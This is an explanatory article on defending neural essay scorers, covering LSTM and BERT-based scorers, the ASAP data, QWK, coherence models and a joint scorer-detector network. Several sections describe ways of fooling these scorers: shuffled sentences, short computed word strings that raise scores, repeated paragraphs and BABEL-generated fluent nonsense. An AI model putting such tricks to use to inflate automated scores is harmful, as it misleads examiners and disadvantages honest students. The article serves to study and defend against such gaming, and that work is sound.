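# Defending neural essay scorers with coherence models, adversarial training and detectors

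## What is a neural essay scorer, and why does it need defending?

Schools and testing companies use automated essay scoring, in which software marks student writing, because it saves time and money. A neural essay scorer is a neural network that learns from essays scored by humans and then predicts the score of a new essay. It can agree closely with human markers on ordinary essays and still give a high mark to an essay whose sentences are in random order. Researchers call it gaming when a writer tries to raise the machine's score without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure. Defenses against gaming either change the scorer or add a separate check.

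The problem is older than neural networks. In 1966 Ellis Page, who founded the field, distinguished the quality an examiner wants to measure, such as good diction, from a countable stand-in for it, such as the share of uncommon words (Perelman, 2020, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*). E-rater, the scoring engine of Educational Testing Service (ETS), takes a similar approach. It extracts features such as grammar errors, word length and sentence variety, and uses a linear regression to turn them into a score (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018, *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*). A student who knows the features can supply them without writing well. Neural scorers learn their own features from the raw text instead of using hand-picked ones, so even their developers cannot easily tell which features raise a score.

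### How the scorer learns

*A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring* (Taghipour and Ng, 2016) described one of the first scorers to work without hand-made features. Its design is simple enough to follow from end to end.

The network turns each word of an essay into an embedding, a list of 50 numbers. Only the 4,000 most frequent words in the training essays have their own embeddings, and all other words share one for "unknown". The embeddings then pass one at a time into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a memory from word to word. At each word, three gates set how much of the old memory to drop, how much of the new word to add and how much of the result to output. The output after word number *t* is *h*ₜ, a list of 300 numbers that depends on that word and on what remains in memory from earlier words.

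An essay of 350 words therefore produces 350 such lists. The network averages them into one list, *m*, whatever the length *M* of the essay:

*m* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*_M) / *M*

One last layer turns the average into a score. It multiplies each of the 300 numbers by a learned weight, adds a constant, and puts the total through the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

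*s* = sigmoid(*w* · *m* + *b*)

Stretching *s* back to the marking scale, say 2 to 12, gives the predicted score.

During training, the human scores are the network's only information about what good writing is. The program compares each prediction with the human score, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and squares the difference. If the human score is 0.8 and the network predicts 0.6, the essay contributes 0.04 to the error. The program then slightly adjusts the embeddings, the LSTM and the last layer to reduce the average squared error, and repeats this over 50 passes through the training essays. Taghipour and Ng kept the version that agreed best with the human scores on a separate set of essays.

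### The ASAP essays and the measure of agreement

Most of the experiments on defending neural scorers use one collection of essays. It comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition that the data-science platform Kaggle ran in 2012 with money from the Hewlett Foundation. The collection holds 12,976 essays by students in grades 7 to 10, written in response to eight essay prompts, that is, eight different questions or tasks. Two people scored each essay. The essay prompts differ a good deal, as the averages in Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, make plain:

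| Essay prompt | Type | Average words | Average sentences | Score range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argumentative | 350 | 23 | 2–12 |
| 2 | Argumentative | 350 | 20 | 1–6 |
| 3 | Reading comprehension | 150 | 6 | 0–3 |
| 4 | Reading comprehension | 150 | 4 | 0–3 |
| 5 | Reading comprehension | 150 | 7 | 0–4 |
| 6 | Reading comprehension | 150 | 8 | 0–4 |
| 7 | Narrative | 250 | 12 | 0–30 |
| 8 | Narrative | 650 | 35 | 0–60 |

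Half of the essay prompts drew answers that averaged eight sentences or fewer, so there is little order for shuffling to disturb. Shuffling a four-sentence answer imitates incoherent writing much less well than shuffling a 35-sentence story.

The competition measured success by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares the machine's scores with the human ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Plain percentage agreement treats a miss by one point and a miss by ten points alike, whereas QWK weights each miss by the square of its size. With *N* possible scores, a human score *i* and a machine score *j*, the weight is (*i* − *j*)² / (*N* − 1)², and

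QWK = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance).

In a small example, a human marker scores ten essays on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, giving three 0s, four 1s and three 2s. The machine matches eight of these scores, but it gives a 1 to one essay that the human scored 0 and a 1 to another that the human scored 2. A miss by one point weighs 1/4 and a miss by two points weighs 1, so the observed disagreement is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. The expected disagreement is the average that would result if the machine's scores (two 0s, six 1s and two 2s) were assigned to the essays at random. On average, 5.2 scores would then be off by one point and 1.2 by two points, for a total of 5.2 × 1/4 + 1.2 = 2.5. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.80. If the machine had given a 2 instead of a 1 to the essay that the human scored 0, it would still match eight of the ten scores, but QWK would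 drop to 0.55.

The LSTM scorer did well by this measure. Taghipour and Ng report an average QWK of 0.746 over the eight essay prompts, against 0.705 for EASE, an open-source scorer with hand-made features that had come third among the 154 teams in the competition. A combination of ten LSTM networks and ten networks of another type reached 0.761. The two human markers agreed with each other at 0.754, slightly more than the combined system agreed with either of them (0.717 and 0.710). Because the ASAP essays were all sincere, QWK on them doesn't measure how the scorer would handle an essay written to fool it.

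### Why sentence order counts for so little

The weakness comes partly from averaging the LSTM's outputs. If each output *h*ₜ depended only on its own word, the average, and therefore the score, would be the same for any word order. The LSTM's outputs also reflect earlier words, so order does matter. But shuffling whole sentences changes which words are adjacent only where one sentence meets the next. A typical answer to the first essay prompt has 350 words in 23 sentences. Suppose, for illustration, that an unfamiliar previous sentence noticeably changes the outputs for the first three words of the next one. Then about 69 of the 350 outputs change, or a fifth, and the rest go into the average much as before. Even the changed outputs need not lower the score, since the last layer was never trained to associate such changes with a low mark.

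Removing the average is not a good solution because it makes the scorer much less accurate. When Taghipour and Ng scored the essay from the LSTM's final output alone, QWK fell from 0.746 to 0.540. A learned weighted average reached 0.731, but it still adds up outputs from across the essay.

The training data matter more, because every scorer that learns from them inherits the same gap. All the essays in ASAP keep their writers' sentence order, so the network is never trained on a good essay alongside a scrambled copy with a lower score. Some weak essays are surely disorganized, but weak essays also tend to differ from strong ones in length and wording, and a network can reduce its squared error by using those differences. Taghipour and Ng observed the effect of length directly by tracking the predicted score word by word as the network processed an essay. The network gave a very low score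 to anything under 50 words, whatever the content, and the scores of good and bad essays began to separate only beyond that length.

Two years later, Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018) tested this directly in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*. They rebuilt the LSTM scorer, took high-scoring ASAP essays and made ten randomly shuffled versions of each. These are perturbed essays, meaning real essays that researchers alter by rule to imitate gaming. Pairwise ranking accuracy (PRA) is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher than its own shuffled version. Guessing would give about 0.5. The scorer's PRA was 0.430, and its total pairwise ranking accuracy (TPRA), which compares the originals with every shuffled essay in the test set, was 0.473. The same scorer had a QWK of 0.739 on the ordinary essays, so poor training does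 not explain its failure to detect the shuffling.

### Overstability and oversensitivity

Singla and colleagues studied the same question in three other scorers. The first, SkipFlow, is an LSTM scorer with extra features meant to capture how coherent the text is as it proceeds. The second, a memory network, compares a new essay with stored examples of each grade. The third adds a single scoring layer to BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. The three scorers had QWKs between 0.74 and 0.78 on ASAP, and Singla and colleagues tested each on 100 essays per prompt.

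Shuffling the sentences changed the scores by 10% in SkipFlow, 2% in the memory network and 3% in the BERT scorer. SkipFlow's larger change is what one might expect from its design. But almost half of the scores that changed went up, whereas a scorer that penalized disorder would have lowered nearly all of them. Shuffling the individual words gave similar results.

To find out why, the researchers used integrated gradients, a method that divides an essay's score among its words by how much each contributed. Shuffling the sentences altered these shares by less than 0.002%, so a word earned about the same credit wherever it stood. They also deleted words from the essays, starting with those that contributed least. The BERT scorer kept 95% of its original QWK with one word in four removed, and the other two scorers could tolerate even more deletions, although the remaining text was no longer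 grammatical. Singla and colleagues conclude that all three behave like bag-of-words models, which score a text by the words it contains and ignore their arrangement. They call this failing overstability, meaning that the score barely changes even when the essay is badly damaged.

The same scorers also had the opposite failing, oversensitivity, in which changing a few words changes the score a lot. Singla and colleagues computed short strings of words unrelated to the essay and inserted them. Their abstract reports that adding only a few words changed the scores of about 95% of essays, but the detailed results vary more. Three-word strings meant to raise the score did so in 41% to 100% of essays, depending on the scorer and the essay prompt, and twenty-word strings did so in 61% to 100%. In some cases the average rise was half of the marking scale. Computing the strings required access to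 the scorer's internal workings, which an ordinary student does not have. But many strings also worked on essay prompts other than the one they came from, so a large number of test takers could use a single leaked string.

Two raters with more than five years in language testing compared 50 samples from each group of tests with the originals to judge whether the score should change. For shuffled essays, shortened essays and essays with false statements added, both said every time that the score should fall, often commenting that they could no longer understand the text. Where the researchers had swapped words for similar ones, the raters wanted a lower score in 78% of cases. For the inserted strings, they recommended a small deduction. Two raters are few, and they had the original in front of them, which makes damage easier to see than in normal marking, but it doesn't take a large panel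 to establish that a scrambled essay deserves a lower score than an orderly one.

The journal version of the study (Kumar, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) kept the title and the headline figures. The measurements date from 2021, and the three scorers follow designs from 2017 to 2019.

### The kinds of gaming text

Shuffled essays are convenient for research because a program can make thousands of them from any set of real essays, but few students would write a good essay and then scramble it. ETS looked early on at what people do when they try to fool a scorer.

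In *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), ETS researchers invited writing experts and others to trick e-rater. The participants received a description of how the engine worked, including some of the cue words it looked for, and wrote essays for the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. Two trained readers marked the same essays without knowing what each writer had intended. In total, 27 people submitted 63 essays. The writers expected e-rater to score 30 of these too high, and they were right about 26. It scored eight of those 26 at least two points above the human average on a scale of 1 to 6. Getting a score that was too low was harder, with 10 correct predictions out of 24. The two readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other, but e-rater's correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. Because the essays were written to trick e-rater, these low correlations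 are weak evidence of its accuracy on a normal test day.

Repetition worked best. Some writers copied the same paragraphs several times, and others repeated one paragraph with light rewording. Rambling and faulty logic also succeeded when the essay used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. ETS later added a flag that sends repetitive essays straight to human raters, as Powers and colleagues noted in 2014.

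Off-topic text may be good prose that answers some other question. A student may produce it without meaning to cheat, by reproducing a memorized passage that only partly fits the question. ETS researchers quoted by Perelman suggested that such memorized text might explain why e-rater scored one large group of test takers higher than human raters did. Gibberish, at the other extreme, consists of random keystrokes or unconnected words rather than sentences.

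Fluent nonsense is the hardest case for a scorer that counts surface features. In 2014, Perelman, then a well-known critic of machine scoring at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator to produce it. Given one to three keywords, the program composes a meaningless essay of mostly well-formed sentences full of long, rare words. Perelman reports high scores from all four engines the group could access, including e-rater and EASE. On ETS's practice site for the GRE, 16 of 38 BABEL essays earned the top score of 6, and 14 of those 16 were 950 to 999 words long. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* page mentions at least one other response, not counted in the 38, that the site rejected with a zero.

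Cahill and colleagues, who work on e-rater, and Perelman agree that no student would hand in such an essay. Cahill and colleagues treat BABEL as an extreme form of gaming that an engine should learn to flag. Perelman thinks the nonsense only exposed a habit that students can learn in milder form, padding essays and memorizing impressive words, and flagging BABEL text does nothing about that habit. His argument is the stronger one for engines designed to reward rare words, but it applies less directly to neural scorers. In the three networks that Singla and colleagues examined, rare words of the BABEL kind tended to lower the score, and the scorer of Taghipour and Ng maps every word outside its 4,000 most frequent to a single entry for unknown words. A neural scorer may still overrate fluent nonsense, but probably for different reasons than e-rater did.

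### Changing the scorer or flagging the response

The defenses fall into two families. The first changes the scorer so that it gives manipulated essays the low marks they deserve. Developers can train the scorer together with a second network that judges local coherence (how well neighboring sentences connect), or they can use adversarial training, which adds perturbed essays with suitable labels to the training data. Both methods provide examples of badly ordered text, which ASAP lacks, but both could make the scorer less accurate on honest essays, which make up nearly all the essays it scores.

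The other family leaves the scorer unchanged and adds a detector, a separate model or rule that flags suspicious responses before or alongside scoring. Singla and colleagues proposed detectors for the two failings they had measured, and testing programs have long used simpler flags for problems such as repetition and off-topic answers. A detector only has to give a warning, not a fair mark, because a person can then read the essay. This requires a person to be available, but Singla and colleagues point to public school systems, including Ohio's, that score essays by machine without human involvement. Detectors can also harm honest students, because any detector will sometimes flag an unusual but sincere essay. Whoever runs the test has to decide how many of these false positives to accept for each attempt at gaming that the detector stops.

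## How does a coherence model tell an ordered essay from a shuffled one?

A coherence model scores how well a text's sentences fit together. Training one doesn't require people to mark essays for coherence, because a program can shuffle the sentences of a well-written text and treat the original as the better version, which it nearly always is. Repeating this thousands of times takes almost no work. Computational linguists trained models this way before neural essay scorers existed, because they wanted software that writes summaries or reports to put its sentences in a sensible order.

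### The entity grid

The best known of the early models is the entity grid. Barzilay and Lapata, in *Modeling Local Coherence* (2008), started from an observation in linguistics that a text is easier to follow when it stays with the same people and things than when it jumps between them. Their program makes a table with one row for each sentence and one column for each entity, meaning a person or thing that the text mentions. A cell contains S if the entity is the subject of that sentence, O if it is the object, X if it has some other role, and a dash if the sentence doesn't mention it. Here are four of the 15 columns for a six-sentence news summary about the antitrust case against Microsoft:

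| Sentence | Microsoft | trial | evidence | tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | X | – |
| 2 | O | – | – | – |
| 3 | S | – | O | – |
| 4 | S | – | – | S |
| 5 | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | S | X | – | – |

The program then moves down each column and counts the transitions from one sentence to the next. Fifteen columns with five steps each make 75 transitions. The pattern "subject, then absent" occurs six times, so its share is 6/75, or 0.08. Four symbols allow 16 possible patterns over two sentences and 64 over three, and the model describes the text using only the list of their shares.

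Shuffling the sentences reorders the rows. Suppose an essay mentions a librarian only in its first three sentences, which gives the column S S O – – –. A shuffle might turn this into S – O – S –. The essay still mentions her three times, but no longer in neighboring sentences, so the shares of the patterns change.

To learn which patterns belong to orderly text, the program gives each one a weight. If Φ is the list of shares for a text and *w* the list of weights, the coherence score is *w* · Φ, and training looks for weights that satisfy

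*w* · (Φ(original) − Φ(shuffled)) > 0

for as many training pairs as possible. Barzilay and Lapata tried this on news articles about earthquakes and on official reports of aviation accidents, using 100 texts of each kind for training and up to 20 shuffled versions of each text. On new texts, the model ranked the original above the shuffled version in 87.2% of the earthquake pairs and 90.4% of the accident pairs.

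When the researchers trained the model on one kind of text and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to between 67% and 70%. They found this puzzling, since the grid contains no words, and suggested that its patterns also reflect the style of a genre. Training on a mixture of both kinds restored most of the accuracy. A model for student essays therefore probably has to be trained on student essays.

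The program must also recognize that "the company" and similar expressions refer to Microsoft. Software that does this relies on sentence order and is close to guessing on shuffled text, so Barzilay and Lapata ran it on each original before shuffling. A testing program that receives a scrambled essay has no original to run it on. A simple alternative is to count two mentions as the same entity only if the nouns are identical. With this method, accuracy was 83.0% on the earthquake articles and 89.9% on the accident reports.

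### Scoring windows of sentences

*A Model of Coherence Based on Distributed Sentence Representation* (Li and Hovy, 2014) replaces the table of entities with a neural network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and scores short runs of neighboring sentences, called windows. Li and Hovy made incoherent examples by taking windows from real articles and replacing the middle sentence with another from the same article. The better of their two versions averaged 92.0% on the earthquake and accident texts, against 88.8% for the entity grid. They describe this as a large improvement over all earlier methods, but the grid did better on the accident reports, with 90.4% to their 86.4%.

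Farag and colleagues adapted the window model to student essays in 2018. Their model processes an essay of 23 sentences, the average length for the first ASAP prompt, as follows.

The network replaces each word with an embedding that other researchers trained on a large body of text. An LSTM then processes one sentence at a time, and its output after the last word, a list of 100 numbers, represents the sentence. Taghipour and Ng's scorer lost accuracy when it used only the last output, but its LSTM had to retain information across a whole essay. The coherence model's LSTM has to do so only until the end of a sentence, about 15 words in this example.

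The network next groups the sentences into overlapping windows of three: sentences 1 to 3, 2 to 4, and so on up to 21 to 23. An essay of *N* sentences has *N* − 3 + 1 windows, so this one has 21. For each window, the network joins the three sentence vectors *x*ⱼ, *x*ⱼ₊₁ and *x*ⱼ₊₂ end to end and applies a convolution, which means that it computes the same set of weighted sums at every position in the essay:

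*q*ⱼ = tanh(*W* · [*x*ⱼ ; *x*ⱼ₊₁ ; *x*ⱼ₊₂])

The result *q*ⱼ is a list of 100 numbers, which the tanh function keeps between −1 and 1. *W* has different weights for the first, second and third sentences in a window, so swapping two sentences changes the weighted sums, whereas a plain average of the three vectors would stay the same.

A sigmoid turns *q*ⱼ into the score of the window:

*p*ⱼ = sigmoid(*V* · *q*ⱼ)

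During training every window has a label *y*ⱼ, which is 1 if its sentences are in their original order and 0 if they come from a shuffle. The network adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the *T* windows of the text:

*L* = (1/*T*) Σ [−*y*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ − (1 − *y*ⱼ) log(1 − *p*ⱼ)]

Only one of the two terms applies to any given window. If the network gives 0.9 to a window in its original order, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gives 0.9 to a shuffled window, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.30, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than slight doubt about a correct answer.

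Once the network has scored all the windows, the coherence score of the essay is their average:

coherence = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_T) / *T*, with *T* = *N* − 3 + 1

### Why the average replaced the product

Li and Hovy multiplied the window scores instead, because they wanted the probability that every window in the text is coherent. Farag and colleagues objected that a single misjudged window can then give a whole essay a very low score. Suppose the network gives 0.95 to 20 of the 21 windows and wrongly gives 0.01 to the other. The product is below 0.004, but the average is still 0.91. Student essays often contain an abrupt turn or an odd sentence, which lowers the average only slightly.

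Multiplication also makes the score depend on length. If every window scores 0.95, an essay of 12 sentences has a product of 0.60 and one of 24 sentences has a product of 0.32, although the network rates their windows as equally coherent. This matters when a program compares essays by different students, but not when it compares an essay with its own shuffled version, which has the same number of windows.

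### The shuffled essays

Farag and colleagues needed coherent essays for training and testing, and assumed that highly scored essays were coherent. They set a minimum score for each essay prompt, such as 10 on the scale of 2 to 12 or the top mark on the short reading-comprehension tasks. This left 2,081 essays, ranging from 72 for prompt 8, which asked for long stories, to 472 for prompt 1. They then made ten shuffled versions of each essay, which added 20,810 incoherent texts.

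About six in ten of the selected essays are short reading-comprehension answers. A random shuffle of *N* sentences keeps any given pair of neighbors together in the right order with probability 1/*N*, so a four-sentence answer keeps a quarter of its neighboring pairs on average. It also gives the model only two windows to judge. The published results are averages over the eight prompts, so the 72 stories count as much as the 472 essays for prompt 1.

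### Comparing an essay with its own shuffle, or with anyone's

The usual test of a coherence model was pairwise ranking accuracy (PRA), which compares each original essay only with its own shuffled versions. Farag and colleagues wanted a stricter test, so they introduced total pairwise ranking accuracy (TPRA), which compares each original with the shuffled versions of every essay.

A toy case with two essays and one shuffle of each illustrates the difference:

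| Essay | Score of original | Score of shuffled version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Both originals score higher than their own shuffled versions, so PRA is 2 out of 2. TPRA also includes comparisons across essays. Original A scores higher than both shuffled versions. Original B (0.6) scores higher than shuffled B but lower than shuffled A (0.7), so TPRA is 3 out of 4.

For the first ASAP prompt, with 472 originals and ten shuffles of each, PRA involves 4,720 comparisons and TPRA more than two million. Farag and colleagues tested the coherence model on its own, next to a version that multiplies the window scores and an entity grid with patterns over three sentences:

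| Model | PRA | TPRA |
|---|---|---|
| Window model, average | 0.946 | 0.689 |
| Window model, product | 0.948 | 0.620 |
| Entity grid | 0.718 | 0.706 |

All three did much better than the LSTM essay scorer, which scored below 0.5 on both measures. A model trained on shuffled text can evidently detect shuffling in student essays. The product and the average do equally well when an essay is compared with its own shuffles, but the average does clearly better across essays, as expected if length distorts the product.

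The window model's high PRA is weak evidence of how it would perform in a real test, where a testing program receives one essay and has no original to compare it with. The program has to choose a cut-off and flag any essay whose coherence score is lower. In the toy case, a cut-off of 0.5 catches the shuffled B but misses the shuffled A, and a cut-off of 0.8 catches both but also flags the honest essay B. No cut-off classifies all four essays correctly, even though the model's PRA on them is perfect.

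TPRA is much closer to this situation because it equals the chance that a randomly chosen original scores higher than a randomly chosen shuffled essay on the same prompt. The window model's TPRA is 0.689, so it scores the shuffled essay higher about three times in ten. As a rough estimate, assuming the coherence scores of original and shuffled essays form two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 5% of original essays would catch only about 17% of shuffled ones.

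The two measures can differ so much because a coherence score depends on more than sentence order. The sentence vectors also carry the student's vocabulary and subject matter, which can make one essay score higher than another regardless of order. An essay and its own shuffle contain the same sentences, so most of this effect cancels out in PRA. In TPRA, the effect of order has to be larger than the differences between students. The entity grid contains no words, which may be why its two results are almost the same. Farag and colleagues offer another reason for the window model's high PRA, which is that they kept the version of the network from training that had the best PRA on a separate set of essays.

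### Later coherence models

Choosing a network by its PRA does not have to produce a large gap. Farag and Yannakoudakis (2019), in *Multi-Task Learning for Coherence Modeling*, selected their own models in the same way and tested them on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, with 20 shuffles of each:

| Model | PRA | TPRA |
|---|---|---|
| Window model | 0.741 | 0.728 |
| Neural entity grid | 0.876 | 0.656 |
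| Whole-document model | 0.877 | 0.893 |
| Whole-document model that also predicts grammatical roles | 0.932 | 0.941 |

The window model's PRA is far lower here than on the ASAP essays. A likely reason is that hundreds of students answering the same question tend to make similar points in a similar order, which a network can learn, while newspaper articles on unrelated subjects have less in common. Li and Hovy saw a similar pattern in their own results. Their model did better on earthquake reports, which follow a fixed sequence of epicenter, injuries and rescue, than on accident reports, which vary more.

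The whole-document model has two levels. A bidirectional LSTM runs over the words to produce a vector for each sentence, and a second one runs over the sentence vectors. At each level the network takes an average with learned weights, so some words and sentences count more than others. The result is one vector for the whole text, which a sigmoid turns into a coherence score. Because the second LSTM runs over all the sentences in order, the score can reflect connections between sentences that are too far apart for a window of three.

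The best version of the network is also trained to predict each word's grammatical role, such as subject, object or adjective modifier, from 39 types. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two errors, with a weight of 0.7 for coherence and 0.3 for grammar. This gives the network some of the information that the entity grid takes from a parser, but it needs the parser only during training. Its TPRA is 0.941, so by the rough calculation above it would catch about 71% of shuffled texts at the same 5% false positive rate, though for newspaper articles rather than essays.

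Farag and Yannakoudakis also checked whether lightly shuffled articles scored higher than thoroughly shuffled ones. They counted how many swaps of neighboring sentences it would take to restore the original order, used that count to measure how similar each shuffled article was to the original, and correlated the similarity with the coherence score. The correlation was 0.260 for their best model and 0.076 for the window model. Both are low, so neither model's score is a good measure of how disordered a text is. The researchers attribute the low correlations to training on only two labels, coherent and incoherent.

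The neural entity grid replaces the symbols S, O and X with learned vectors and applies a convolution down the columns. Its TPRA was the lowest of the four models. Farag and Yannakoudakis attribute this partly to training on pairs, which only requires the network to score an original above its own shuffle. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves their ranking unchanged, so the training does not put different texts on a common scale. This does not explain the window model's gap on the ASAP essays, because that model was trained on fixed labels of 1 and 0.

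From about 2019, researchers also built coherence models on transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. One design scores two neighboring sentences at a time. It represents each sentence by the average of its BERT word vectors, combines the two sentence vectors with their difference and product, and computes a score for the pair. The text's score is the average over all pairs. Farag, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models*, measured a PRA of 0.971 for this model on *Wall Street Journal* articles, against 0.945 for the version without BERT. BERT vectors also raised the best whole-document model from 0.932 to 0.961. The researchers remarked that the shuffling task might be fully solved, at least for news. Success at this task does not necessarily show that a model can recognize incoherent writing.

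Other models process the text as a whole. *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (2021) describes one that consists of XLNet, a language model similar to BERT, and a single layer that turns its output into a score. It outperformed older models only when the researchers trained XLNet as well as the last layer. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) combines the entities used by grid models with discourse relations, the logical links between sentences such as cause or contrast.

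Like the neural entity grid, the XLNet model trains on pairs, each made up of an original text and an incoherent version of it. The loss for a pair falls to zero once the original scores higher than the incoherent version by a set margin, however high or low the two scores are. Before using such a model on single essays, a testing program would therefore have to score a large sample of honest essays to learn which scores are normal for each prompt.

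## What does training the scorer and the coherence model together achieve?

A coherence score is hard to act on alone, because a value that is normal for a weak essay may be suspicious for a strong one. In 2018, Farag and colleagues addressed this with a network that predicts both an essay score and a coherence score for every essay and compares them. The two should be close for an honest essay. If someone shuffles the sentences of a good essay, the coherence score should drop, but the essay score should stay high because sentence order barely affects it. The network treats a large gap between the two scores as a sign of manipulation.

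### Two branches and their labels

One branch of the network, Taghipour and Ng's LSTM scorer, predicts the essay score, and the other, the window model, predicts the coherence score. Each branch has its own LSTM and output layer, and they share only the word embeddings. During training, the errors of both branches adjust these embeddings, so the numbers for each word have to suit both tasks.

The training data combine the ASAP essays with shuffled versions of the high-scoring ones. Farag and colleagues trained on only four of the ten shuffles of each high-scoring essay. Using all ten made the essay scores less accurate and hardly changed detection. Even four shuffles per essay make up a large share of the data. For the first essay prompt, the 472 high-scoring essays produce 1,888 shuffled texts, more than the 1,783 real essays.

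Every text has two labels, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Text | Label for the essay score | Label for the coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| Real essay | Its human score | Its human score |
| Shuffled essay | The human score of the original | 0 |

A real essay that scored 10 on the 2-to-12 scale has a label of 0.8 for both essay score and coherence. Its four shuffled versions keep the 0.8 label for essay score but have a label of 0 for coherence.

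Nobody has marked the ASAP essays for coherence, so Farag and colleagues used the overall score as a rough substitute, reasoning that the two tend to be correlated. A well-organized essay with thin content therefore gets a low coherence label, and a rambling essay that impressed the marker for other reasons gets a high one. This makes the coherence branch partly a second essay scorer, and a teacher couldn't use its output as feedback on organization. The substitute is still useful for detection. When the window model was trained alone, every window from an original essay had the label 1, whatever the essay's quality. In joint training, a real essay's two labels are always equal, so the gap between its two predicted scores should be small whether the essay is weak or strong.

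The other odd choice is to give a shuffled essay the same essay score as its original. Farag and colleagues had two reasons for this. They expected that labels of zero would make the essay branch predict zero too often. They also wanted the essay branch to remain insensitive to shuffling, so that the network would rely on the coherence branch to detect it. If both predictions fell for a shuffled essay, there would be no gap between them to measure.

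### How the network flags an essay

The rule for flagging needs a threshold. Farag and colleagues took the *M* shuffled essays in the development set, which is separate from both the training and the test essays, and averaged their gaps:

threshold = (1/*M*) Σ (essay scoreᵢ − coherence scoreᵢ)

If the gap for a new essay is larger than this, the network flags the essay and gives it a score of zero. Otherwise the essay gets the score that the essay branch predicted, and the coherence score has no further effect.

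As an example with invented numbers, suppose the development set has five shuffled essays with gaps of 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.25. The threshold is their average, 0.50. A test taker then submits a strong essay on the first ASAP prompt with its sentences shuffled. The essay branch predicts 0.80, which would be 10 points on the scale of 2 to 12, and the coherence branch predicts 0.15. The gap of 0.65 is above the threshold, so the network flags the essay and the score is zero. The same essay in its proper order might have predictions of 0.80 and 0.74. That gap of 0.06 is below the threshold, so the essay receives 10 points.

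If the coherence branch had instead predicted 0.45 for the shuffled essay, the gap would have been 0.35, too small for a flag, and the shuffled essay would also have received 10 points. Under this rule a shuffled essay loses either all its points or none, so the network is a scorer with a built-in detector rather than a scorer that has learned to factor order into its scores.

Comparing two predictions has an advantage over setting a fixed cut-off for coherence. A student's vocabulary and subject matter affect both predictions, so subtracting one from the other probably cancels some of that influence, much as in PRA.

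### Results on ordinary and shuffled essays

To test whether a simpler combination would do as well, Farag and colleagues trained the scorer and the coherence model separately and joined their internal outputs afterwards. They used the scorer's averaged list of numbers representing the essay. The coherence model represents each window with 100 numbers, and they kept the largest value of each number across all windows. They then used kernel ridge regression, a standard regression method, to predict one final score from the two lists together.

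| Model | QWK on ordinary essays | PRA | TPRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM scorer | 0.739 | 0.430 | 0.473 |
| Outputs joined after separate training | 0.719 | 0.614 | 0.567 |
| Joint network | 0.724 | 0.770 | 0.777 |

The joint network is much better than the plain scorer at ranking original essays above shuffled ones, and the improvement is statistically significant on both ranking measures, PRA and TPRA. It is only slightly less accurate on ordinary essays, with a drop in QWK of 0.015 that is not statistically significant, and its QWK is still above the older EASE scorer's 0.705. Combining the two models' outputs after training them separately also improves ranking, but the gain is only a little over half as large on PRA and less than a third as large on TPRA. That method also gives a single number for both quality and order, with no separate flag for poorly ordered essays.

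The joint network has a lower PRA than the window model alone (0.770 against 0.946) but a higher TPRA (0.777 against 0.689), mostly because of the all-or-nothing rule. A flagged essay scores zero, so it ranks below practically every original. An unflagged shuffled essay keeps its score from the essay branch, which ranks it against the originals more or less at random. It therefore makes little difference whether a shuffled essay is compared with its own original or with someone else's, so the two measures are nearly equal.

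### How many shuffled essays the rule catches

A testing program would want to know what share of shuffled essays the network flags. Farag and colleagues do not report this share, but PRA allows a rough estimate. Call the share *c*, and let *r* be the chance that the original wins when its shuffled version has escaped the flag. If the network almost never flags an original, then

PRA = *c* + (1 − *c*) · *r*, and so *c* = (PRA − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

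The value of *r* is an assumption. It should be near the range between 0.43, the plain scorer's PRA, and 0.50, the PRA expected from guessing, because the essay branch learns from labels that do not distinguish an essay from its shuffles. The share is 0.270/0.50, or 54%, if *r* is 0.50, and 0.340/0.57, or about 60%, if *r* is 0.43. The same calculation from TPRA, with *r* between 0.473 and 0.50, gives 55% to 58%.

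These figures could be too high. Shuffled essays with a lower essay score are more likely to go undetected, because their gap is smaller, and such essays would score below their originals more often than chance. If *r* were 0.60, the share caught would be only 43%.

A catch rate of a little over half is about what the threshold alone would produce. Farag and colleagues set it at the average gap of shuffled essays, and when values spread evenly around their average, half lie above it. If a few essays have unusually small gaps, they pull the average down and somewhat more than half lie above it, as in the invented example, where three of the five gaps exceed 0.50. So even a coherence branch that separated shuffled from honest essays perfectly could miss nearly half of the shuffled ones. In the example, a threshold of 0.20 would catch all five shuffled essays without flagging the honest one,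 whose gap is 0.06.

The real network may have similar room for improvement. Farag and colleagues plotted the predictions for three randomly chosen essay prompts, and the essay and coherence scores were much further apart for the shuffled texts than for the originals. They did not publish results for other thresholds, so it is unclear how many more shuffled essays a lower threshold would catch, or how many honest students' essays it would wrongly flag.

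At the threshold they chose, the network wrongly flagged only 0.382% of the ASAP essays, or roughly 50 out of 12,976. The rate among good essays must be higher, because weak essays hardly ever have a gap large enough to trigger a flag. If all 50 were among the 2,081 high-scoring essays, the rate for that group would be 2.4%.

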